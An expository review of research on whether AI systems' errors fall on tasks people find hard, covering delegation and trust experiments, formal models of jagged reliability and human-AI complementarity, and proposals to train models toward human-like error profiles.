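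An experiment tested the prediction by having participants choose 60 times whether a person or an AI system should answer a mathematics problem. After each choice, they saw whether the answer was right. Half were grade-school problems, of which people solved 78% and the AI system 66%. The other half were high-school problems, of which people solved 23% and the AI system again 66%. The colour of a border showed which kind each problem was. At the end, participants made a better-paid decision about who should answer ten problems of each kind.

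Some participants saw an AI system called "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others saw a "black box" with no human features. After all 60 rounds, 55% of the Morgan group made the best choice, which was to give the hard problems to the AI system and the easy ones to people, compared with 73% of the black-box group. Another 34% of the Morgan group and 15% of the black-box group gave the AI system both kinds of problem. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that human-like presentation encourages people to project human difficulty onto the system.

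The groups had only 59 and 58 members, so the difference in over-adoption is about 20 people compared with 9. In an earlier run with 309 participants, over-adoption was also lower with the black box, but the share making the best choice was no higher. Many of those participants seem to have misjudged how hard the two kinds of problem were for people, so Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the problems by school level in the second run. The black box also made participants expect less of the system from the start, but the difference in over-adoption remained after adjusting for this.

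Over-adoption also lost few right answers in this experiment. Over the 20 final problems, the best choice produces 14.4 right answers on average, giving everything to the AI system produces 13.2, and giving everything to people produces 10.1. At these success rates, someone who gave up on the AI system after seeing it fail a few grade-school problems would lose far more right answers than someone who trusted it with everything. This comparison would change in work where a wrong answer does serious damage.

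Dreyfuss and Raux also cite two studies in which professionals misjudged AI. They report that in the 2023 version of the study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants with access to GPT-4 suffered a net loss of productivity when they misjudged whether a task was beyond the model's competence. In the other study, high-quality AI predictions failed to make radiologists more accurate because the radiologists gave them the wrong weight. Neither result proves that human projection was to blame, since people can misjudge a tool in other ways, but both show that expertise in a job does not guarantee good judgement about when to rely on AI in it.

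### Which errors cost trust

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied how people react to errors that no sensible person would make, using Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a stored question whose answer people have checked, so when it errs, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. Someone who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install the seat, or a discussion of baby food brands. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily have misunderstood the question in the first way.

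Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of answers in real conversations. In each pair, users had asked the same thing in different words and received equally useless answers, but one answer was a more understandable mistake than the other. Parents rated the answers' usefulness and reasonableness. Then 905 current or expecting parents each read three good answers followed by two bad ones, with half seeing the understandable mistakes and half the strange ones. The strange mistakes reduced participants' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust in it by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable ones. In the next three weeks, 1.3% of the group that saw strange mistakes used the chatbot (about 6 people),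 compared with 3.3% of the other group (about 15).

This is evidence that human-like errors help a product keep its users, but a developer should be careful about treating that as the goal. The parents who saw the strange mistakes judged Dewey too harshly, since its answers are mostly very useful, but with a worse chatbot the same reaction would have protected them. Strange mistakes are also easier to notice. A tired parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food will ask again, but might read a whole page on installing the seat before realising that it does not answer the question. The experiment measured whether people kept using the chatbot, not whether they would catch more of its errors if the errors were human-like.

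A later experiment found that people were much less sensitive to which tasks a system fails. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 participants an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The researchers drew a random price each time, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool, so participants did best by bidding what they thought the chance was worth.

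Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Participants bid slightly less after the tool failed on easy diagrams (23 cents on average) than after it failed on hard ones (25 cents), but the gap could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger gap, partly because a 2022 experiment by Papenmeier and others had found that people thought a predictive model less accurate when it made mistakes on tasks described as easy.

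The small gap is hard to interpret. With their number of participants, Anthis and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 5 cents or more, and 5 cents is nearly as large as the whole effect of going from one failure to five. They also averaged bids over new diagrams of varying difficulty. Someone who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for complex ones, and averaging would tend to cancel out the two changes. The result therefore shows how much people wanted to use the tool overall, but provides little evidence about whether they had learned where it fails.

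Easy failures did lower participants' survey ratings of how useful they expected AI to be by more than hard failures did. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five easy failures also bid significantly less than those who had seen five hard ones, though Anthis and colleagues found this difference only in an exploratory analysis. Perhaps people who follow AI have already heard that it makes silly mistakes and are no longer shocked by them. If so, the penalty for strange errors may shrink as more people get used to these systems.

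### How a better model can do worse

Mistakes on easy tasks can make people trust a system too little, but impressive answers can lead them to use it for tasks it will fail. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* that this misplaced trust can make one model perform worse in use than another, even if it is at least as good on every question.

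Their example has two models. Model 1 gets every arithmetic question right and everything else wrong. Model 2 also gets every arithmetic question right and can do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn earlier. Model 2 does at least as well as model 1 on every question. But someone who tries model 1 will soon find that it can only do arithmetic, and will use it only for that. Someone who sees model 2 solve multivariable calculus will probably conclude that it can do mathematics in general, and give it all three kinds of question. If there are 100 of each, model 1 answers 100 questions and gets all of them right, while model 2 answers 300 and gets 200 right.

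Ordinary benchmarks test every model on the same questions, but people decide what to use each model for, so the questions a model gets in use depend on the model. Vafa and colleagues define the performance in use of a model *f* as the sum, over all questions *x*, of *h(x|f)* × *t(x)*. Here *h(x|f)* is the share of the model's use that goes to question *x*, and *t(x)* is 1 if the model answers that question correctly and 0 if it does not. They prove that if two models each get some questions right and others wrong, and one gets right everything the other does, there is some pattern of use under which the better model performs worse. The proof does not show how often this happens.

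Whether model 2 is worse also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Its user gets 100 more right answers than the user of model 1, but also 100 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two users are equally well off. Model 2 is worse if a wrong answer does more harm than that, as it might in medicine or engineering, and better if wrong answers are easy to discard.

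Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise by collecting 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. For example, seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy did not affect what they thought of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore used an algorithm to pick pairs that were more likely to change people's beliefs.

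These changes were fairly predictable. BERT, a small language model from 2018, was trained to predict whether someone would revise their estimate, using the two questions and whether the model being judged had answered the first one correctly. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple formula that used only whether the first answer was right scored 60%, and GPT-4, given ten examples, scored 64%. Wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change people's beliefs. Because people generalise in consistent ways, a developer could in principle estimate in advance which successes will give users false confidence.

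Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's predictions to estimate how well people's expectations matched eight models' real performance. They scored the match at different thresholds for how likely a model must seem to be right before a user relies on it. At 50%, the score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. At 99%, each wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight at 50% and the worst at 99%, while the reverse was true of Alpaca, a much weaker model.

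Vafa and colleagues show that a better model can attract more misplaced confidence, but the reversal they found is small. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on how likely people thought the model was to answer correctly on the questions it got wrong. On average, they put that likelihood at a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, and at most a few points higher for GPT-4. Any difference probably arose because GPT-4 got the first question right more often, which raised expectations for the second. People made each judgement after seeing only one answer, and both the models and people's familiarity with them have changed since.

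Some of their examples of misplaced confidence involve similarity between questions rather than difficulty. Meta's Llama-2 70B kept track of players swapping positions in a story about a soccer match, so people expected it to manage an almost identical story, but it failed. Both questions were about equally hard for a person. Training a model to fail only on hard questions would help with this kind of error as long as the story counts as easy, but users who expect similar results on similar questions are also relying on the model to be consistent.

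### Learning an unfamiliar pattern

If people could learn where a system fails, it would matter less whether its failures looked human. Most participants in the delegation experiment did learn, and even with the human-like presentation, 55% had found the best division of work after 60 tries. But learning was easy in that experiment, because a coloured border marked each problem's type and feedback came immediately after each choice.

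Earlier experiments by Bansal and others (2019) also used a simple setting. Participants judged whether a product was defective, with advice from an AI system that they could accept or override. They earned money for right decisions and paid steep penalties for wrong ones. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) point out that the boundary between AI success and failure is simpler in such tasks than in translation, where the output can go wrong in many ways and people have to work out whether a flaw matters.

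Han and colleagues therefore designed a more realistic test with 45 participants. Each participant listened to short French recordings, divided into sentences, and saw an English translation by the speech recognition system Whisper. The participant could replace the translation of any sentence with a professional one before a separate AI system used the English text to answer a question about the passage. Each replacement reduced the reward, and participants lost points if they missed the sentence that led the AI system to a wrong answer, so the best strategy was to replace only the sentences with serious errors.

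Over 16 passages, participants who knew French well or moderately well got better at predicting failures. Those with only basic French did not, and tended to request more replacements to be safe. Participants learned most easily from surface signs, such as unnatural or incomplete translations, noisy recordings, and words that sound alike. They had the most trouble learning from topic. Whisper did worse on sport than on science, but participants did not manage to use this difference, even though they knew every passage would be about one or the other.

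Participants had mostly learned to spot a bad translation once they saw it. That is useful, but they would have needed the topic to predict in advance which passages would go wrong. A fluent translation with a wrong number or a missing "not" also doesn't look wrong, which may be why people so often accepted wrong answers in Zhou and colleagues' second human study.

Participants who could read Whisper's transcript of the French had the highest average score, 49.8 points compared with 46.9 without help. The transcript helped people with intermediate French most, while fluent speakers scored lower with it, perhaps because they listened less carefully. Other participants saw highlights on the parts of the translation that an automatic checker had flagged as wrong. They had the highest accuracy, 70% compared with 65% without help, but the lowest score, 38.5, because they often gave up points to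 replace any translation with a highlight. Highlights can help people catch errors without teaching them anything about the system. These comparisons rest on four to seven people at each level of French, and the checker compared the translation with a perfect English version, which real users would not have.

The high number of errors also made learning easier than it would normally be. Han and colleagues chose the passages so that 11 of the 16 contained a translation error that caused a wrong answer. A user of a system that fails once in a hundred tasks would need about 1,100 tasks to see as many failures, and would have to notice each one. As models improve, their remaining failures become harder to learn because there are fewer of them.

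Anthis and colleagues distinguish alignment, which is how well a system matches people's prior expectations, from clarity, which is how certain people are about what it can and cannot do. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach, because people need fewer examples. But a system can be clear without being human-like. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and cannot hold a conversation, and everyone knows what to expect of it. Anthis and colleagues suggest an experiment that would vary how easily people can notice the pattern of errors separately from how difficult the failed tasks are. It would test whether people want systems to be human-like or only predictable, which the existing studies cannot settle.

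### Changing the model or changing expectations

One remedy these studies suggest is to make models fail where people expect them to. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that the people who rate answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback could consider how hard a task is for humans, or how reasonable a mistake is. In an interview, Raux described the aim as maximising a success rate weighted by what people infer from each success or failure (Zaino, 2025, *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*).

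If the weights on mistakes reflect how much trust people lose after each one, as the parenting chatbot example suggests, training will remove the mistakes that annoy people and leave the ones they forgive or fail to notice. People would then trust the model more, but not necessarily with better reason. It would be safer to weight each mistake by the harm that results when someone relies on the answer, including harm from other tasks they wrongly hand over because of it. The data from Vafa and colleagues suggest that the harm from those other tasks is at least partly measurable.

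The mathematics experiment also shows that a developer can bring a model closer to what people expect without making it worse at anything. People predicted about 90% success on the easiest problems and about 65% on the hardest, but ChatGPT got about 80% on both. Raising its success on easy problems would correct people's overconfidence. They would still underestimate it on hard problems and check its answers more often than they need to, which takes extra time but is much less dangerous than leaving wrong answers unchecked.

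The other remedy, changing what people expect, can work on existing systems, and the black-box presentation improved decisions with almost no extra effort. However, it mainly made people less sure that the AI system would resemble a person, and they still had to learn from experience which problems to give it. Companies also have a reason not to adopt it, since Dreyfuss and Raux note that human-like features increase users' trust. They suggest simple notices about where a system does well and badly, and Vafa and colleagues suggest interfaces that help people see this, but neither study tested these measures. A notice that only warns of possible mistakes would not help people decide which answers to check.

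People can probably learn to expect frequent failures on a recognisable kind of task. It is much harder to see how they could learn to predict rare failures scattered among easy questions, with no visible sign that anything is wrong. No notice could describe where those failures occur, and few users would see enough of them to work it out. Of the two remedies, only changing the model has much chance of working for such errors.

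## Formal models of predictable and complementary errors

In the earlier comparison of systems A, B and C, a user who checked an answer always noticed if it was wrong. Real reviewers miss errors, and they probably miss more of them on tasks they find hard. That can reverse the ranking of A and B.

### Three ways of using the same two systems

In this invented example, half of all tasks are easy for people and half are hard. System A, which has the human-like profile, solves every easy task and gets 20% of the hard ones wrong. System B gets 10% of each half wrong, so both systems err on 10% of all tasks. A reviewer catches 90% of the errors on easy tasks and 30% of those on hard tasks, and corrects every error they catch. The table gives the share of all tasks that end in an undetected error.

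| Way of working | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer checks everything | 7% | 4% |
| The reviewer checks only the hard half | 7% | 8.5% |
| A perfect expert does the hard half, and nobody checks the rest | 0% | 5% |

If the reviewer checks every task, B is better. All of A's errors fall on hard tasks, where the reviewer misses 70% of them. Half of B's errors fall on easy tasks, where the reviewer misses only 10%. The reviewer therefore misses B's errors on 4% of all tasks, with 0.5% coming from the easy half and 3.5% from the hard half.

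A reviewer who has time to check only half of the tasks, and picks the hard ones, does better with A. A's unchecked easy answers are all right, while B's include errors on 5% of all tasks. Handing the hard half to a perfect expert helps A even more, since the expert takes over every task that A would get wrong. A real expert would make mistakes too, but the same ones whichever system did the easy half, so A would keep its lead of five percentage points.

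The human-like profile helps when people use it to direct limited attention or to decide which tasks to give to someone else. It hurts when the reviewer is weak on the same tasks as the system. A student who uses a chatbot for work above their level is in that position, because they are least able to spot mistakes on the questions A gets wrong.

The middle row is also less favourable to A than it looks. B's reviewer would do better to check the easy half, where they catch nearly every error. That would leave errors on 5.5% of tasks, compared with A's 7% for the same number of checks. If both reviewers make the best use of their limited time, A ends up with fewer errors only when the reviewer's catch rate on hard tasks is more than half their rate on easy ones, which here means more than 45%. But few people would think to check only the easy answers, and they would have to know that B's errors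 are evenly spread.

### Reliability that users cannot see

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans works out what happens when users know only how good a system is on average. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer to each task is a number that follows a random walk (a Brownian motion) along the line, so neighbouring tasks usually have similar answers. The system has the right answer at random points with average density λ, and it estimates the answers in between by drawing a straight line from each point to the next. For a task at distance *u* from the point on its left and *v* from the point on its right, the expected squared error is σ² = *uv*/(*u* + *v*). This error is zero at the points and greatest halfway between them, so the system can be reliable on one task and unreliable on another close by.

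A user who relies on the system gains 1 − σ²/*q*, and a user who does without it gains 0. Here *q* is the user's tolerance for error, which is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. A "blind" user, who cannot see σ² for a given task, must accept or reject the system for all tasks based on its average error.

That average is easy to get wrong because of the inspection paradox. Gans compares the system to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Similarly, most tasks fall into the wide gaps between the points where the system is right. When the points are random, the gap around a typical task is twice the average gap, and the average error is 1/(3λ). A blind user should therefore adopt the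 system only if *q* is at least 1/(3λ).

Suppose the user can see σ² before each task and relies on the system only when σ² is below *q*. This user always gains something, even from a system that a blind user should reject, because some tasks lie close to a point where the system is right. By Gans's formulas, at the threshold where a blind user gains nothing, the informed user relies on the system for about three tasks in five and gets about a third of the benefit of an error-free system. The advantage of being informed is greatest at that threshold, because a much worse system has few regions where the user should rely on it, and a much better one is reliable almost everywhere.

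Gans treats a larger or better-trained system as one with a higher λ. Doubling λ would shrink the bridge's spans to 1 and 4 metres, but people would still spend 80% of the crossing on the long ones. The average error halves but the jaggedness stays the same, which he thinks helps explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise. However, this result depends on new points falling at random. Developers could instead fill the widest gaps, and Gans shows that this is the best use of their effort, because a point in the middle of a gap reduces the average error in proportion to the square of the gap's length. The model therefore assumes that jaggedness survives growth, so it isn't evidence that it does.

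The factor of two has a similar weakness, because it compares users' experience with a benchmark that counts every gap once, whatever its length. A benchmark that sampled tasks as users do would give the right average. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, another version of the paper, Gans (2026) makes the more general point that an organisation loses more than one would expect from the benchmark exactly when the system performs worst on the tasks the organisation uses it for most.

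### Learning where a system works

Most users have to infer σ² from experience. In the model, they assume that the system is about equally reliable on similar tasks, so checking one answer also helps them judge the system's reliability on nearby tasks, and less so on distant ones. Gans supposes that they always test the system where they are least sure of its reliability. After *t* checks, their greatest remaining uncertainty is at most roughly proportional to γ/*t*, where γ measures how complicated the pattern of reliability is and grows with *t*.

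Halving the upper limit on uncertainty takes many more checks when tasks can differ in more ways. For one moderately rough kind of pattern, it takes about 4 times as many checks if tasks differ in two ways, and about 64 times as many if they differ in ten. The result guarantees that uncertainty will not stay above a certain level. Gans calls it a speed limit on learning, but it does not rule out faster learning. It is still plausible that people who give a system one kind of structured task soon learn when to trust it, while people who ask it about everything struggle to.

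Few users test a system so methodically. Those with a lot to lose rely on it only for tasks where they already have evidence that it is safe, so they learn nothing about how it does on other tasks. If a new version improves on those other tasks, they neither notice nor benefit until they try them. The pessimistic firm in Dreyfuss and Raux's theory never adopts AI for much the same reason. Gans also assumes that a new version is never worse at any task. If it can be worse, users' old evidence may mislead them even on tasks they thought were safe.

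This model does not include human difficulty, but it would affect users' initial beliefs. Users would start with a roughly correct idea of where a system with a human-like difficulty profile is reliable, so they would need far fewer checks. Checks help much less when failures depend on a feature that users ignore when judging whether two tasks are alike, such as the spelling of the words. Inferring reliability from similar tasks can even do harm, as when the user of Vafa and colleagues' second model sees it solve advanced calculus and then trusts it with simpler calculus.

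### When a team beats both of its members

Catching a few of a system's errors is enough to improve on the system alone, but complementarity is harder because the team must also beat the person alone. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) illustrates this with doctors who grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. On their own, the doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and an algorithm by 0.5. In the three cases below, there are two equally common types of patient, and the doctors' final grade puts 75% of the weight on their own grade or the algorithm's, whichever is more accurate for that type of patient.

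| Case | Doctors' error (type 1, type 2) | Algorithm's error (type 1, type 2) | Team's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest differences | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Large differences | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Both worse on type 1 | 1.48, 0.02 | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.45 |

In the first case, the team does worse than the algorithm alone, even though the doctors lean the right way. In the second, the averages are the same, but each side is much better than the other on one type of patient, and the team beats both. The third case matters most for human-like profiles. Both the doctors and the algorithm do worse on type 1, so the same patients are hard for both, but they still complement each other because the gap between them varies so much between patient types. A system can therefore share people's ranking of difficulty and still add to what they can do.

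Donahue and colleagues give an exact condition for a team to beat both the person and the algorithm. Let *h* and *a* be the errors of the person and the algorithm on a given type of case, *H* and *A* their averages, and *w* the weight given to the person's judgement. If the algorithm is at least as good on average, the team beats both when (*H* − *A*) × (average of *w*) is less than the covariance of *w* with *a* − *h*. The person's weight must rise on the cases where the algorithm is weak relative to the person, by enough to make up for the person being worse overall. A team cannot meet this condition if the person always gives the algorithm the same weight, or if one side is at least as good as the other on every type of case. In this model, a team therefore could not beat a system that outperformed people on every kind of task.

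Complementarity also leaves some patients worse off. In the second case, the average error for type 2 rises from 0.35 for the doctors alone to 0.46 for the team. Donahue and colleagues prove that no team can beat both of its members and improve on the person's own results for every type of case.

Their theory assumes that, on each type of case, the team's error lies somewhere between the person's and the algorithm's. It leaves out the gain from pooling two independent judgements of the same case. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied this gain using 4,800 distorted photographs, which 145 people and five image-recognition programs sorted into 16 categories. The researchers combined the judgements by formula, so no participant saw a program's answer.

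In their theory, if two judges are equally able and ρ is the correlation between their judgements, their combined evidence is √(2/(1 + ρ)) times as strong as that of either one. The gain is 41% when ρ is 0, 20% when it is 0.4, 8% when it is 0.7, and nothing when it is 1. The measured correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, and about 0.7 between two people or two programs. A person could therefore gain more from a somewhat less accurate program than from another person of equal ability.

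The two must still be fairly close in ability. Steyvers and colleagues found that a person and a program could beat both a pair of people and a pair of programs only within a narrow range of differences in ability. Lower correlation is also not always better. If one judge's evidence is half as strong as the other's, it adds less as the correlation ρ rises to 0.5, where it adds nothing. Above 0.5, it becomes useful again, because the weaker judge's mistakes show what the stronger one has probably got wrong too. A formula can use this information, but a person reading a chatbot's answer is unlikely to.

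The image programs date from the 2010s, and newer results are less encouraging. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on the correlation between human and AI errors and reports that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of forecasting benchmarks. Prompts meant to make the models' errors run opposite to people's helped little. A theorem in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) shows that a person and a system that are each right 80% of the time can gain from working together only if their error correlation is below 0.8, and that two that are nearly perfect need a correlation close to zero. The exact limit depends on the assumptions. The formula from Steyvers and colleagues allows some gain at any correlation below 1, though only about 5% at 0.8.

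### The price of erring alike

These results count against training a system to make the same mistakes as its users, because the more their errors overlap, the less either can correct the other. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be as independent of human judgement as possible, and they note that this conflicts with the aim of building models that imitate how people think.

Shared errors do more damage when people fail to allow for them. Someone who treats a system as an independent second opinion will take its agreement as confirmation, even when both are making the same mistake. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this neglect using a measure of overlap, λ (unrelated to the density in Gans's model). If λ is below one half, advice always improves on the person's own judgement. Above that, it helps only if the system is accurate enough. At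 an overlap of 0.75, advice less than half as precise as the person's own judgement leaves them worse off than ignoring it would. The same problem arises when one AI system checks another.

How much of this applies to a human-like profile depends on how closely the errors have to match. Suppose a person solves all 100 easy tasks and fails 40 of 100 hard ones, while a system with A's profile fails 20 of the hard ones. If the system's failures on hard tasks are unrelated to the person's, the two fail together on 8 tasks on average. If the system fails only where the person fails, they fail together on 20. Its difficulty profile is the same in both cases. Concordance requires errors to fall on hard tasks, but not on the same tasks that a particular user gets wrong.

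However, concordance also increases the number of shared failures. A system with B's profile, which fails 10 tasks in each half, would share only about 4 failures with this person if its failures were otherwise unrelated to theirs. Concentrating the errors on hard tasks doubles the number of shared failures, which neither can correct.

In an economic version of this trade-off, problems require two kinds of knowledge. Ide and Talamàs (2026), in *The Turing Valley*, study which kind of AI would maximise people's income from work, and the answer depends on whether a person and a machine can combine partial solutions. Suppose a person knows enough of the first kind for 90% of problems and enough of the second kind for 40%, and the two requirements are independent. Alone, the person solves 36% of problems, as does a jagged system with the opposite strengths. Together they solve 81% if they can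 combine partial solutions, and 56% if one of them has to solve the whole problem.

A smoother system, with enough of each kind of knowledge for 65% of problems, solves more on its own (42%) but fewer with the same person (59% or 52%). Ide and Talamàs find that a deliberately jagged system maximises labour income when partial solutions combine and people are strong enough in one kind of knowledge. When only whole solutions are useful and people are weak enough in one kind, the best system for workers is good at everything. For example, a mathematician can combine partial solutions by repairing one bad step in a proof, but a patient who must accept or reject a diagnosis as a whole gets less out of a system whose strengths differ from their own.

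### Predictable without being human-like

System C was predictable but not human-like, because it failed only at one easy task, counting the letters in a word. Suppose such tasks make up 10% of the total, C always fails them, and its developer announces this. The reviewer from the first example checks only those tasks, catches 90% of the errors, and leaves 1% of all tasks wrong. With A, the same reviewer makes five times as many checks and leaves 7% wrong. C's errors are easy to find and occur on tasks the reviewer is good at. The user could also do those tasks themselves.

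The jaggedness profiles that Morris and colleagues propose could help developers announce such weaknesses, but an announcement is useful only if people can recognise the tasks it describes. People can follow the rule "do not ask it to count letters", but "it sometimes fails when the wording is unusual" is too vague to apply. Developers who can describe a weakness clearly can often repair it, or send those tasks to other software, such as a calculator. So the errors that remain after a few rounds of repair will probably be ones that nobody can describe simply. Human difficulty is a cruder guide to where a system will fail, but people can apply it without an announcement, and it stays roughly the same when the system changes.

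### What a confidence signal would replace

If every answer came with a perfect signal of whether it was right, nobody would need to guess from the task's difficulty, and neither A nor B would leave undetected errors. A's profile would become a disadvantage, because someone would have to redo the wrong answers, and all of A's are on hard tasks. If the reviewer could solve 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, 7% of all tasks would remain unsolved with A and 4% with B, the same as when the reviewer checked everything.

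A system's stated confidence can make task difficulty redundant for predicting errors, even if it predicts them imperfectly. Let *s* be the stated confidence and *d* the difficulty of the task for people. Difficulty adds nothing if P(right | *s*, *d*) = P(right | *s*). For a calibrated system, this means that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time on easy and hard tasks alike. Calibration alone is a weaker condition, because the 80% can be an average of 95% on easy tasks and 65% on hard ones. A user who also considers difficulty would then predict errors better than one who looks only at stated confidence.

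With a cruder signal, concordance is clearly useful. Suppose a warning flag appears on 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Out of 100 tasks, A and B each produce 16 flags. With B, 44% of the flagged answers are wrong, whether the task is easy or hard. With A, the five flags on easy tasks are all false alarms, which the user can ignore, and 64% of the flagged answers to hard tasks are wrong. Each system also makes three errors that carry no flag. To find them, the user of A has to check only the 39 unflagged answers to hard tasks, while the user of B has to check all 84 unflagged answers.

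Gans suggests extending his model by adding noise to the user's view of σ². With little noise, the user does almost as well as with a perfect signal, but as the noise grows, they end up accepting or rejecting the system with almost no information about σ². The noisier the signal, the more another clue, such as how hard people find a task, can help.

Difficulty also has two advantages that do not depend on how noisy the signal is. People can judge it before the system answers, so a manager can decide in advance which jobs to give to an expert. It also does not come from the system, so even if A gave every answer with complete confidence, its user would still know to check the hard ones.

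## Attempts to train models towards human-like errors

A language model gets its abilities from training, so a human-like difficulty profile would probably have to come from training too. Developers choose a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from what they want, and gradually adjust the model to reduce it. If the loss only counts right and wrong answers, a mistake on a child's sum raises it as much as a mistake on an olympiad problem. Most proposals for making errors more human-like would change either the loss or the training data.

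### Changing which mistakes cost most

Zhou and colleagues want the loss to include both difficulty concordance and the errors people make when checking a model's answers. These two additions can conflict. The reviewer in the earlier example catches 90% of the errors on easy tasks and 30% of those on hard ones. If that reviewer checks every answer, 10% of the easy errors and 70% of the hard ones go undetected, so a loss that counts undetected errors would penalise a hard error seven times as heavily as an easy one. Training would mostly remove errors on hard tasks, which lowers concordance. If the reviewer checks only the answers to hard tasks, all of the easy errors and 70% of the hard ones go undetected, so the loss would penalise easy errors more heavily and the two additions would agree.

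Counting undetected errors amounts to training a model for the team's result rather than its own accuracy. The developer then has to know how people will use the model. A model trained for radiologists who read every scan might work badly in a clinic where staff read only the difficult ones.

Schneier and Sanders suggest penalizing less intelligible mistakes more heavily. That penalty depends on what a mistake looks like, not on how hard the task was. A model that overlooks the word "not" in a simple question makes a mistake that anyone can understand, so the penalty would be light, even though few users would have checked the answer to such an easy question. Neither proposal came with an experiment.

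### Training on how people think

Mineault and colleagues argue that models are unreliable at whatever their training data leave out. Text records what people concluded, but seldom the attention, doubts and changes of plan that led them there. They call the missing part "cognitive dark matter", which includes monitoring one's own work, dropping a failing strategy, and common sense about other people. In their chess tests, for example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code never changed its approach over several rounds of feedback, although it had already loaded software that could check whether a position was legal. They hope that models trained on the missing processes will fail less often, and in ways people can anticipate and correct.

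They propose three types of data:

- **Estimates from cognitive models.** Researchers fit a mathematical model of how people plan or decide to the behaviour of many people. It gives estimates of things nobody can observe directly, such as which options a person was weighing, and researchers can use it to generate training data. The precedent is the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who described problem solving as a search through a tree of possibilities, an idea that AI researchers have since used successfully.
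- **Traces of the process.** These include eye movements, mouse movements and recordings of people thinking aloud as they work. Mineault and colleagues cite a study in which rewarding a model for good intermediate steps improved its mathematics. They also cite work in which people picked the odd one out of three images, and their choices helped make image models more accurate and robust.
- **Brain recordings paired with behaviour.** Researchers have adjusted audio and video models to fit brain activity, which improved the models' results on some tasks involving meaning and social understanding. Other studies found that training on brain data made models harder to fool with deliberately misleading inputs.

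All of this evidence concerns accuracy and robustness, and as Mineault and colleagues present it, none of it shows that people became better at predicting a model's errors. The study of intermediate steps in mathematics also used automated supervision, so it supports training on steps in general but provides little evidence about human steps.

Most of the brain data that Mineault and colleagues want to train models on does not exist. They surveyed 21 large collections of brain recordings and found them heavily skewed towards vision and language, which models already handle well. They suggest collecting about 500 hours of recordings as a first milestone, a figure based on neuroscience collections that many researchers have reused. Nobody yet knows how much brain data a model would need. Mineault and colleagues say that whether this training would work is an open empirical question, and concede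 that ordinary AI research may get rid of jaggedness first.

Models from GPT-4 onwards fail less randomly over long tasks than GPT-3 did, which is the change in the ratio of the 80% to the 50% time horizon described earlier. Mineault and colleagues guess that this happened because developers began to train models for much longer after the models had learned to predict text. The timing fits, but much else changed between those models.

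### Comparing errors image by image

Vision researchers had a way of measuring human-like errors before language models became popular. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed *error consistency*, which measures whether two judges get the same individual images wrong. They start with the share of images on which both judges are right or both are wrong, *c*_obs. Two accurate judges will agree often by luck alone, so they calculate the agreement to expect if the errors were unrelated. For judges with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ this is

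*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

Error consistency is then

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

A κ of 0 means that the two judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same images.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard image-recognition networks on line drawings, silhouettes, and photographs that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. On the silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time and the networks 54%, so a typical person and network would both be right or both be wrong on about 52% of the images by chance.

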